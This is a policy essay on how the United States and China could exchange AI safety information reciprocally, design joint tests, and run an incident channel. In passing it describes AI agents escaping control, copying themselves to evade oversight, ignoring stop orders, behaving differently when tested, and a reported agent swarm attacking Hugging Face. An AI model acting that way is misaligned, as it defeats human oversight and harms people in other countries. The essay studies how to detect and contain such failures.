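Whether the objection is decisive depends on how much the Americans benefit from their own disclosure. In the invented exchange, they lose 1 by disclosing information. Suppose that disclosure also makes a Chinese accident less likely, and that this extra safety is worth 2 to the Americans. They now gain 1 overall by telling China, even if they get nothing back. Withholding the information would punish China but would also deprive the Americans of that gain. Chinese officials could work this out, so they might not believe a threat to withhold it. If the extra safety were worth only 0.3, the Americans would still lose 0.7 by disclosing, and they could reasonably ask for something in return.

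The answer therefore depends on who suffers if the other side remains ignorant:

| Information | Who is at risk if the other side doesn't have it? | Should disclosure depend on reciprocity? |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that an AI agent has escaped control and may reach foreign networks | Both countries, and others | No |
| Signs that terrorists are using AI to develop a biological weapon | Both countries, and others | No |
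| A way to contain or correct a dangerous model that adds little to its abilities | Both countries, if an accident could spread | Usually not |
| Detailed results of one company's safety tests | Mainly the side without the results | Often |
| Methods for drawing out a model's hidden dangerous abilities | Both, but the methods can also help attackers | Only with strict limits, or not at all |
| Chip stocks, unreleased abilities or military uses | Mainly the side trying to assess its rival | Yes, if the two sides discuss them at all |

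Sheehan offers a rough test for safety techniques. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to use it. The figures are illustrative, and researchers could rarely measure both effects so precisely. The test also leaves out an indirect effect. A company that finds a cheap way to make a model safer may release the model sooner or give it more freedom, which would offset some of the safety gain.

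A country known to share its warnings freely also gives its rival less reason to send any. If China accepted every American warning and returned none, the Americans would still be safer than if they had said nothing, provided each warning protected them too. They could press China to reciprocate by withholding other information, such as a detailed account of how a company tested its latest model, while still telling Beijing when an agent had escaped. The warning could also leave out how the agent got past its safeguards, unless Chinese engineers needed that detail to stop it.

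## What can be exchanged, and how can each side check that it got its share?

A reciprocity rule fails if either side can meet its quota with worthless reports. American and Chinese experts who want to trade information need to know how much the information would improve safety, how much harm it could do if it leaked, and whether the recipient can check that it is genuine. These considerations often conflict. A laboratory's account of how an unreleased model got around its controls could help another laboratory prevent the same failure, but it could also help an attacker, and an outsider would have almost no way to check it.

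### What a safety discussion can give away

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that experts could discuss without leaking sensitive information. Both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They worried about proliferation, which means telling a rival how to build more dangerous systems. They also worried that participants might reveal how advanced their country's systems were when their government wanted to keep this secret.

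Proliferation can happen in a conversation entirely about safety. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to steer away from harm, but also more useful for everything else, including attacks. Guest and Williams therefore prefer to share techniques that add little to a model's usefulness, such as methods for detecting abnormal behavior. They also recommend work on accidents that happen when many AI systems interact, as simpler algorithms did in the "flash crash" on financial markets in 2010. Neither country can easily prevent such accidents alone, because the systems may belong to companies in both.

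Participants can reveal a model's abilities without describing it. If an American engineer says that her company has started testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, her Chinese counterparts may infer that the newest one can. A delegation that talks mostly about cyberattacks may give the impression that its models have become better at hacking. Wrong inferences can also do damage, because a country that overestimates its rival may race harder to catch up. Guest and Williams add that participants might hint at impressive secret projects, and that these hints are hard to verify during a live discussion. They suggest that a debriefing might help participants notice distorted impressions.

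Questions of governance carry less risk because experts can compare how much access outside auditors should have, or whether a country should regulate AI through one agency or several, without mentioning any unpublished result. Americans might learn from this too. Guest and Williams point out that a well-known survey of experts on good safety practices seems to have included only people at Western institutions, so Chinese experts may know of useful practices that it missed. But they concede that many discussions would be more productive if participants could mention unpublished findings, though doing so would also make those discussions riskier.

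Safety tests are the most difficult case. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, testers push it to do so with carefully written prompts or extra training, so instructions for the test also partly explain how to get that help. Guest and Williams would rather share ways of testing whether a model can evade human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. It is harder to see how a rival would turn that ability into a weapon. They admit that this distinction is imperfect, because such tests may also help developers build more capable agents. Sharing a testing tip that is useful only for very advanced models also reveals that the person offering it probably has one.

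Singer proposes similar limits. He wants the two countries to compare how they organize red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before release. Under his limits, an engineer could explain how many people attacked a model and who could delay its release, but not how the team got it to disclose sensitive data.

### What the recipient can check

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas: verification, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each, the researchers considered whether cooperation could advance the most capable AI, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. They concluded that verification and protocols were easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though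 they didn't advise against cooperation on the harder two.

Verification here means checking a claim that someone has already made. If a company says it trained a model on a particular dataset, an inspector can try to confirm or refute this. An evaluator trying to discover what was in the dataset would learn much more. Verification therefore tends to reveal less, although an inspector who visits a data center to count its chips may also notice how the company guards the building.

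Bucknall and colleagues use the Open Skies Treaty to show how countries can limit what an inspector sees. Its members allowed one another to make unarmed surveillance flights over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight. A similar arrangement for AI might let foreign testers send questions to a closed model and receive only the scores. The testers would also want to keep their questions private, which early experiments suggest is possible. If the two countries built the testing software together, one of them could hide a flaw in the software and use it to cheat. The researchers propose developing such tools in public and paying people to find the flaws.

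The table below applies these ideas to some possible disclosures. Its ratings are illustrative and do not come from either group of researchers.

| Possible disclosure | Value to safety | Danger if it leaks | How the recipient could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on how much access outside auditors get | Moderate | Low | Read the rules, though this won't show whether companies follow them |
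| Results of a harmless test on an open-weight model | Moderate | Low | Run the same test |
| Methods for testing whether a model evades oversight | High | Moderate | Try them on its own models |
| An account of a past failure and its repair | High | Moderate to high | Ask for records, which may be incomplete |
| Test results for an unreleased model | High | High | Impossible without some access to the model |
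| Methods for drawing out a model's knowledge of biological weapons | High | Very high | Try them, which creates the danger |

The recipient can most easily check things it can run for itself. These include the most dangerous item in the table, because anyone who confirms that the method works now has the weapons advice. Test results for an open-weight model are less valuable than some other information the two sides have, but they are a better place to start because a second test can expose a false report without revealing any company's secrets.

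### Where American and Chinese practices overlap

An exchange is also easier if both countries already do what they would be reporting on. Siddiqui and colleagues compared government and company documents and graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. Overlap was moderate for model evaluations, external audits and adversarial testing (trying to make a system fail), and weak for risk assessments and information disclosure. Negotiators would probably agree more easily to swap test results than to set a general rule about what developers must disclose.

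Even moderate overlap can hide important differences. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested how models handled hazardous chemicals, but it classed these under "content security," alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were more concerned with whether AI made it easier to develop a weapon than the internet alone did. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a forbidden subject and still fail the American one by helping with a series of innocent-looking steps. If each side reported only that its model had passed a "chemical safety test," neither would learn much from the other's result.

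The comparison is also old. The researchers collected the 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese, in April 2024. Much of the American material came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A government can recommend testing in a public document without agreeing to show anyone the results.

At a Track 2 meeting in Beijing in October 2025, American and Chinese participants agreed that interoperable evaluation methods, which would let each country interpret the other's results, could be a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) also notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security," so it doesn't correspond neatly to what Americans mean by "AI security."

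In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao Qian supports joint discussion of evaluation and safety testing. On the American side, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) published an argument that sharing testing standards was politically achievable, partly because the standards mostly affect civilian products. The people making these arguments all favor dialogue, so their agreement doesn't show that either government would accept the idea.

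### Kimmel's poll

Former negotiators are less hopeful. In 2026 Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in US–China talks under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks. Respondents rated 12 topics for an official dialogue from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress on the topic, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

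Former officials and people from unofficial talks broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but those from unofficial talks saw the topics as more urgent and thought progress was more feasible on nearly all of them. Only two topics scored above 50% for feasibility among the former officials: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software.

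When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that current or near-future models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from terrorists and other non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

He recommends that a working group begin with the first three, because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. The group would start with information that is easy to share and move on to closer cooperation. It would need to stay within Singer's limits. The danger of biological weapons gives both governments a reason to talk, but it also makes detailed test methods unusually risky to share.

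The poll is far too small to rank the topics reliably. If one former official had changed a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average would have risen by more than half a point. The consistent gap between the groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same 13 people rated every topic. One or two very optimistic respondents could have raised all 12 averages. Kimmel found the respondents through his professional contacts and, for the second group, referrals, so they may not be typical even of people who do this work.

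The former officials may have been more pessimistic because they had seen talks fail, or because they knew less about recent cooperation between scientists. The poll can't separate these explanations. It also didn't include Chinese officials, and feasibility depends largely on their willingness to cooperate. On nuclear risk, Sun Chenghao suggests in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that the two countries build on their existing principles instead of rushing into detailed military talks, because mutual transparency about strategic weapons will be difficult to achieve soon. The former officials rated this topic as feasible, but they may have been thinking of another joint statement, which would be compatible with Sun's view.

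### Parallel definitions

The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary shows one way to get written contributions from guarded participants. Each team writes its own definitions, and the American half, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), stresses that its definitions are not official, so the experts can contribute without committing their government.

At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). By June 2026, the dialogue had held 14 rounds and each side had released three reports on terminology.

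The definitions also raise questions that a more practical exchange would have to settle. The American team defines "loss of control" as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, perhaps because it deceives them or copies itself. The definition sets no minimum duration, so an agent that ignored a stop order for ten seconds might qualify. The team reserves "catastrophic risk" for events that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a country's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An AI system that shut down every hospital in a large city would probably not meet this threshold, so experts who want to exchange reports of failures need a much lower one.

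The teams have used a similar method for longer answers. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* contains contributions from members of both delegations. The Tsinghua center later published its own collection on the subject, in March 2026, with six essays by Chinese experts. When both sides answer the same question in writing, it is easier to see which of them has avoided part of it.

The glossary has been less successful at influencing policy. Li notes in his China Focus essay that there is no mechanism for bringing its definitions into the work of the US government's standards agency.

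### The series that met in Thailand

When Jack Shanahan, the former Pentagon AI chief, joined another Track 2 series in about 2020, the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. They then moved on to procedures for testing military AI. In an exercise about a pilot's death, they used invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, to avoid accusing either military.

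Before the May 2024 meeting in Thailand, the American team told DefenseScoop that it hoped to finalize proposed testing standards, part of which dealt with accidents. A former senior US official on the team said China would probably not let the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates crashes, examine a Chinese military accident. The United States would be just as unlikely to admit Chinese investigators. The participants were therefore trying to write rules for how a country should investigate its own accidents. The rules were meant to assure the other country that investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed.

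AI laboratories could use the same approach. A company that would never let foreigners inspect its servers might still explain who investigates when an agent escapes, what records they keep, and who decides when the agent can run again. An explanation is weaker evidence than an inspection, because the company could describe a procedure and not follow it. But if the company later disclosed an accident, the other side could ask for the records the procedure requires.

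In December 2024 CNAS described a set of "model practices" for testing military AI, which American, Chinese and international delegations had discussed and revised for nearly two years. They probably came from the same series, since the subject, the timing and the kinds of participants match. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which appears to be the text, calls for tests in conditions as close as possible to those the system will operate in. It also calls for measures to establish where test data came from and who has handled them. An outsider could not easily check whether a military had done this, but the records would be useful after an accident.

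Critics worry that such meetings help Chinese intelligence. Shanahan said he understood the skepticism and walked into every meeting "with my eyes wide open." The former official replied that Chinese note-takers would only deliver the American message faster. That argument is convincing for draft standards that the team had already discussed with the Pentagon. It suggests that other delegations should bring only material they would be content for the other country's intelligence service to read.

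### Advice to organizers

The best-known practical advice for organizers comes from Guest and colleagues, also writing for IAPS. They studied the Pugwash Conferences, a 1975 conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, a series of workshops on AI ethics, and handbooks on Track 2 diplomacy. They said they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues, so their recommendations are informed but untested suggestions.

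One recommendation is to meet somewhere with fairly good relations with both countries, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and to keep speakers' identities confidential. Organizers might also announce only some participants' names. If the main group reaches a deadlock, organizers can split it into working groups. Facilitators should point out when people are talking past each other. Donors can also affect a dialogue's reputation. The Pugwash Conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because one of their main donors, Cyrus Eaton, had a reputation for favoring communism.

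Organizers should also make sure everyone understands how much influence each participant has. Suppose a Chinese researcher supports delaying the release of dangerous models, and her company releases one the next month. The Americans may think she misled them, unless they knew she had no say in releases.

Guest and colleagues suggest that organizers consider publishing a summary after the meeting. The summary could show that experts in both countries take the risks seriously, which might keep either country from neglecting safety on the assumption that the other will. It need not attribute any remarks.

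Their advice that participants solve problems together rather than negotiate conflicts with strict reciprocity, because experts who know that someone is counting their disclosures may behave like negotiators. Organizers could reduce this problem by having one record-keeper from each side do the counting, without involving the scientists.

### An exchange in five steps

The hypothetical example below concerns whether an AI agent stops when its operator tells it to, a subject that matters for safety and involves little information about weapons. Experts have tried parts of this design, but no American and Chinese teams are publicly known to have tried all of it together.

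| Step | What people have tried | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Matched delegations | Track 2 teams that include scientists and former officials | Teams with equivalent roles and a written statement of what each member may discuss |
| Written answers | The Brookings–Tsinghua memos, definitions and essays | Answers to identical questions, released at the same moment |
| A test of the same model | Joint tests by American and British government institutes | A joint US–China test |
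| A log | Assessments of the nuclear dialogue, written afterward | A shared record that both sides keep as they go |
| A review | A deadline that the nuclear dialogue's American sponsor set after it had lost patience | A review that both sides schedule before they begin |

The organizers start by matching the delegations. Each side sends an engineer who has tested AI agents at a company, a researcher from a testing institute, an official attending in a private capacity, and a record-keeper. Before the meeting, each delegation lists the subjects its members cannot discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts in this way. This will take some work because, as Asia Society points out, neither government has a single body that can test models and also has authority over national security and diplomacy.

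The delegations then answer the same ten questions in writing. They might say whether their laboratories test if agents obey stop orders, how often the agents have failed, and what the engineers changed as a result. A delegation can answer each question in full or choose one of three replies that can sound like the same evasion in conversation: "we have not tested this," "we don't know," or "we may not say."

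Both delegations send their answers to a neutral host, such as a university in Singapore, by an agreed deadline. The host releases both sets together, or neither if one is missing. This keeps either delegation from cutting its answers to match the other's. If the delegations didn't trust a host, each could first send a digital fingerprint of its file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. The fingerprints would expose later edits, but one side could still read the other's answers and then refuse to send its own.

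Next, the teams test the same open-weight model. Each writes 100 tasks in which an agent does ordinary office work on a simulated computer and, halfway through, receives an order to stop. Both teams run all 200 tasks with the same model copy, settings and grading rules. They write the tasks after the model's release, so its developer cannot have trained it on them. Bucknall and colleagues note that overlap between training and test data can inflate scores.

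Suppose the American team finds that the agent ignored the order in 24 of the 200 tasks, while the Chinese team reports 30. A difference this small could easily be chance, because a model can behave differently when it repeats the same task. If the Chinese team reported 60, the two teams would compare their records task by task. They might find that one had used a different setting or had counted a slow response as disobedience. If they still disagreed, a third laboratory could repeat the test.

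The choice of model could cause trouble. If the model came from a Chinese company, the Chinese team might feel that only its country's product was being judged. The teams could begin with a model from a third country, or test one model from each of their countries.

American and British institutes have shown that joint testing is practical. Bucknall and colleagues cite the two institutes' 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and a pilot exercise by an international network of AI safety institutes. But these tests were between friendly governments. As far as the public record shows, Chinese and American institutes have tested each other's models only separately.

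The record-keepers log each contribution as it arrives. They identify the delegation but not the speaker, and they note whether the information was already public and how the other side checked it. An invented log might look like this:

| Contribution | Supplied by | Already public? | How the other side checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's policy on stopping agents | United States | Yes | Read the published version |
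| 100 test tasks | United States | No | Ran them |
| Results for the shared model | United States | No | Compared them with its own |
| 100 test tasks | China | No | Ran them |
| Results for the shared model | China | No | Compared them with its own |
| An account of an agent that ignored a stop order, and of the repair | China | No | Could not check it |

Each side has made three contributions, so a simple count shows a balanced exchange. Excluding information that was already public puts China ahead three to two. Also excluding anything the recipient couldn't check leaves two each. The delegations should agree on a count before the meeting, because afterward each will be tempted to choose the one that favors it. The Chinese account of the failure may still be the most valuable item in the log, and a rule that gave it no credit would discourage anyone from offering another.

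The last step is a review, perhaps six weeks later. Each delegation privately decides what it learned and whether any laboratory will change its practices. The leaders then meet to check whether the exchange met the conditions they set at the start. They might require that both sides answered at least seven questions, that the teams explained any large difference in their test results, that each side supplied something new that the other could check, and that nobody leaked the answers. If the exchange fell short, they could repeat this stage with fewer questions instead of ending the talks.

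If it succeeded, each team could run the 200 tasks on a closed model that a company in its country already sells. The other team could check some of the results by running the same tasks on that model, where the company allows access. The teams would test unreleased models later, if at all. For that they would need a method both sides accept, like the agreed sensors of the Open Skies Treaty. It might be a neutral laboratory that runs the tasks and tells the other country only the score.

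The exchange is too slow for emergencies, so a warning about an escaped agent should go straight through the governments' incident channel.

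## How could the official dialogue and its incident channel be made reciprocal?

The two governments have agreed to set up the incident channel but published very little about how it will work. They still have to settle which incidents it covers, how fast a warning must arrive and what happens if one side stays silent. The safest approach is to send urgent warnings without conditions and apply reciprocity to things each side can observe, such as whether the other answers when contacted.

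### What the governments agreed

After meeting He Lifeng on September 20, 2026, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

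Within a week both governments had announced an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council texts, which match almost sentence for sentence. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They use different terms for AI and give slightly different dates. The American text also says the two countries "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese text says they agree on its establishment, though translation may explain that difference. Neither passage on AI requires a government to report anything, names the agencies that will run the channel or defines an incident.

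In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways to test models and exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command," according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) says the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, but that Bessent did not say when it would start or how alerts would work.

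The trade section of Bessent's speech describes a more exact bargain than the AI section does. The two countries agreed to identify $30 billion of goods in each direction for better tariff treatment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), and officials on either side can add up the other's list. The AI section has no such measure, so a delegation could say it had exchanged "best practices" after giving one lecture about documents its companies had already published.

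China's stated aims are broader than the incidents and testing that Bessent's speech was about. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" as well as guard against risks, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). If these agendas remain separate, the new dialogue could repeat the mismatch that spoiled the Geneva talks in 2024.

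### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions," as Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

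The two halves of Bessent's description also differ. A drone that picks its own target has made a military decision, but a general might not call one strike a major military action. The Chinese phrase doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because Wang had already used similar words in October about AI development in general. China may have accepted a new military commitment or repeated an old position that Bessent interpreted generously.

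The roles were reversed in May, when Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal result of that month's summit and Washington issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society. A commitment that only one side has described is a poor basis for reciprocity, since the other side can later say it never agreed. The governments could avoid this by publishing the same short text in both languages, as they nearly did in September.

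It is also unclear whether the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange planned for November. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported in October that Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, hoped that first meeting would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. He thought both were feasible.

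### Why alerts are hard to reciprocate

A government that sends an alert admits that something has gone wrong in its own country. The alert may embarrass a leading company, reveal what an unreleased model can do, or give the other side a reason for sanctions. Keeping quiet avoids all of this, and the other side may never find out about the incident.

The invented exchange used earlier to compare reciprocity rules shows how much this matters. At three American disclosures for each Chinese one, each side had a reason to stay honest if it gave enough weight, *w*, to the next round. That calculation assumed that each side always notices when the other cheats. Suppose instead that it notices with probability *p*. The lowest *w* that keeps a side honest then rises from *c*/*b* to *c* / (*c* + *p*(*b* − *c*)), where *b* is what the side receives in each round and *c* is what it gives up:

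| Chance that the other side discovers a hidden incident | Lowest *w* for American honesty | Lowest *w* for Chinese honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.83 |

In the earlier example, *w* was 0.63, which was enough for both sides. If each side discovers only half of the other's hidden incidents, 0.63 is no longer enough for either.

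The chance of discovery probably differs between the two countries. OpenAI has published accounts of its agents' misbehavior, and American journalists pursue such stories. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese firms published detailed information about novel risks involving their products. The group presents China's AI investment as part of a military strategy, so it is not a neutral source, and its review covers public reports, not what companies tell regulators. But the result fits other evidence that American companies publish more about incidents. Beijing can therefore check American alerts against the news more easily than Washington can check Chinese ones.

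This also reduces the value of some American alerts. If the White House tells Beijing about an incident an hour before the company announces it, China gains only an hour's notice. A fair count would account for how much earlier each alert arrived than the public news, and whether the recipient could use the extra time.

These calculations matter less when one country might mistake the other's dangerous accident for an attack, because the country responsible then has a strong reason of its own to report it. Lawfare gives the example of an American autonomous military system that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The United States would want China to know that the system's actions were unintended.

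### The unanswered call of 2023

A warning sent through an incident channel is useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises. The PLA did not connect the call, according to Kimmel. China's defense ministry later said that by shooting down the balloon, the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation.

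The line was working and China had not formally suspended it, so Beijing seems to have refused the call in order to show its anger. That is a bad sign for a channel the two countries would need most when relations were poor. Kimmel warns that a hotline could go unused in the same way during a politically sensitive AI incident.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of IAPS write that American calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after the midair collision near Hainan in 2001. They add that a call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice.

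Elmgren and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should run the AI channel because political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. This would probably help, but less than they hope. The hotline that failed in 1999 and 2001 connected the two capitals, not just their armed forces, and in 2022 China suspended climate talks along with military ones. A better reason for optimism is that an AI incident could threaten both countries. The earlier calls were about clashes between them, but an AI agent attacking banks in both would give Beijing a practical reason to answer, even if it was angry about something else.

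### Who would answer

The two governments would also have trouble choosing equivalent people to staff the line. The 2026 talks have run mainly through trade officials. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the American side. Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to be involved.

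The American government's main experts on testing advanced models work at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but these are voluntary, and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. CAISI's reports on Chinese models could also make it an awkward partner for Beijing.

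China has no direct equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutions. Several members test models, but the association itself does not. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American export blacklist. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks, but Asia Society says it lacks the technical skill, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI services, has more authority at home and can reach the top leadership quickly.

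Elmgren and Koh suggest that each side pair diplomats with specialists. The State Department would lead for the United States with CAISI's support, and China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration. The State Department has experience with this kind of work because it hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control messages with other governments. The suggestion is sensible, but Bessent and He would have to hand over part of a subject their teams have been coordinating.

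The two offices can be organized differently as long as they can do the same job. Each needs someone on duty at all hours who understands a technical alert and can reach senior officials and the right company's engineers within minutes. If an American officer can reach OpenAI at 3 a.m. but the Chinese officer has to wait for a ministry to open, the channel is unequal even if the two officers have equivalent titles.

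Companies would have to take part for this to work. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a missing element of the American proposal. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with industry representatives in its technical groups, modeled on the regular maritime safety talks between the two militaries. Participants would agree on definitions, share routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterward.

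### What counts as an incident

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response." They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually performs worse. They would also leave out clearly hostile acts by either state, which other channels can handle.

This threshold may be too high. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, where Chinese companies publish models. Chinese officials would surely have wanted a warning, but an American official could have argued that the attack didn't require a large-scale response. Bessent's phrase "threaten national security" has a similar weakness, because each government would decide privately what threatened it.

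A better test might be whether an AI system is outside its operator's control and can reach computers in another country. Officials could answer this quickly, before anyone knew how much damage the system would do. Less urgent cases could go into a quarterly summary. Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers, each with its own procedures.

The governments would need a common scale to sort incidents. One possible starting point is version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, which grades risks and covers loss of control. The United States has less to offer in public. Under an executive order of June 2026, its national security agencies are developing tests to decide which models have dangerous hacking abilities. The benchmark is classified, so on this point American negotiators would be the ones asking for openness while keeping their own standard secret.

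### The form and the deadline

Officials will have little time to write a careful explanation in an emergency. A group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyberattack, leaving the other government minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A fixed form in both languages would save time and make evasions easier to spot. It might ask:

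- when the sender discovered the incident, and whether the system is still running;
- what the system has done and which networks it has reached;
- how the recipient can recognize and block it;
- what the sender does not yet know;
- who can answer technical questions, and when the next update will come.

Elmgren and Koh recommend drawing on existing templates, including a reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

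The third item also makes an alert more believable. A government that had deliberately launched an attack might well call it an accident, but it would usually undermine the attack by telling the target how to block it. If the instructions work, the recipient has some evidence that the sender wants the system stopped.

Deadlines are harder to set because a government cannot report what its companies have not told it. California gives companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, which is far too long for an alert. The two governments could promise to send a first message within an hour of learning about an incident and a fuller account within three days. They would then need domestic rules that make companies report sooner. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that it may take too long to mature.

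They also want the channel to be voluntary and to impose no enforceable commitments. Governments would find such a channel easier to accept, but a country that concealed an accident would not be breaking any promise. One compromise is to keep sending an alert voluntary but require the other side to answer. Each government could check that the other was meeting this requirement, because it would know within minutes whether someone had answered, even though it can't reliably tell whether the other has hidden an incident.

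### Keeping the line in use

Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the channel "warm." Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking." They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that also has a project to build a crisis communication system that is hard to disrupt. Such a system could be important because an AI agent might disable the networks that carry ordinary messages.

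Test messages suit strict, one-for-one reciprocity because they take little effort and contain no secrets. The two sides could take turns sending one each week at an unannounced hour, and both could record how long the reply took. If replies slowed only at night, the problem would probably be staffing. If they stopped the day after new sanctions, both governments would learn before an incident that political disputes could interrupt the line.

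### Blame and silence

Laboratories in both countries have reason to fear that the other government would use an admission against them. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude arguments about who was responsible. The governments could go further and promise not to publish an alert or cite it as grounds for sanctions. They could still act on the same facts if they learned them elsewhere, since otherwise a company could avoid punishment by reporting first. Such a promise would be fragile, because members of Congress who heard about an alert could still demand sanctions, and Chinese state media could still use it to attack an American company.

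The last rule concerns silence, which is normal on an emergency line. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of a serious incident in any three-month period, and its government reports only half of such incidents. After one silent quarter, the chance that it has hidden an incident is about 11%. After four, the chance that it has hidden at least one is about 38%. On these invented figures, one silent quarter would be weak evidence of a hidden incident, but a silent year would be a fair reason to ask questions.

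Each government could therefore send a short statement every quarter that either lists its incidents or says it knows of none above the threshold. Officials hiding an accident would then have to lie in writing, which is riskier than saying nothing. If the other side later learned of an unreported incident, it would first ask about it through the channel and allow perhaps two weeks for a reply. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the company never having told its government.

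If one side did not reply, the other could delay its next contribution to the exchange of testing practices, but it should keep sending urgent warnings. A delay would hurt both sides, because laboratories in both countries need to know how to build secure test environments and how to evaluate models that behave differently once they recognize a test. At the October Brookings event, Sheehan suggested that the two sides discuss both topics.

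### Doubts about any hotline

Some analysts expect little from the channel, however well the governments design it. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) called an AI incident hotline "of questionable value" because of problems with earlier crisis lines. Harjani thought the American proposal was an easily achievable way to build confidence, but questioned whether the two countries would use it effectively. None of these rules would force a government to admit an accident that it was confident it could hide.

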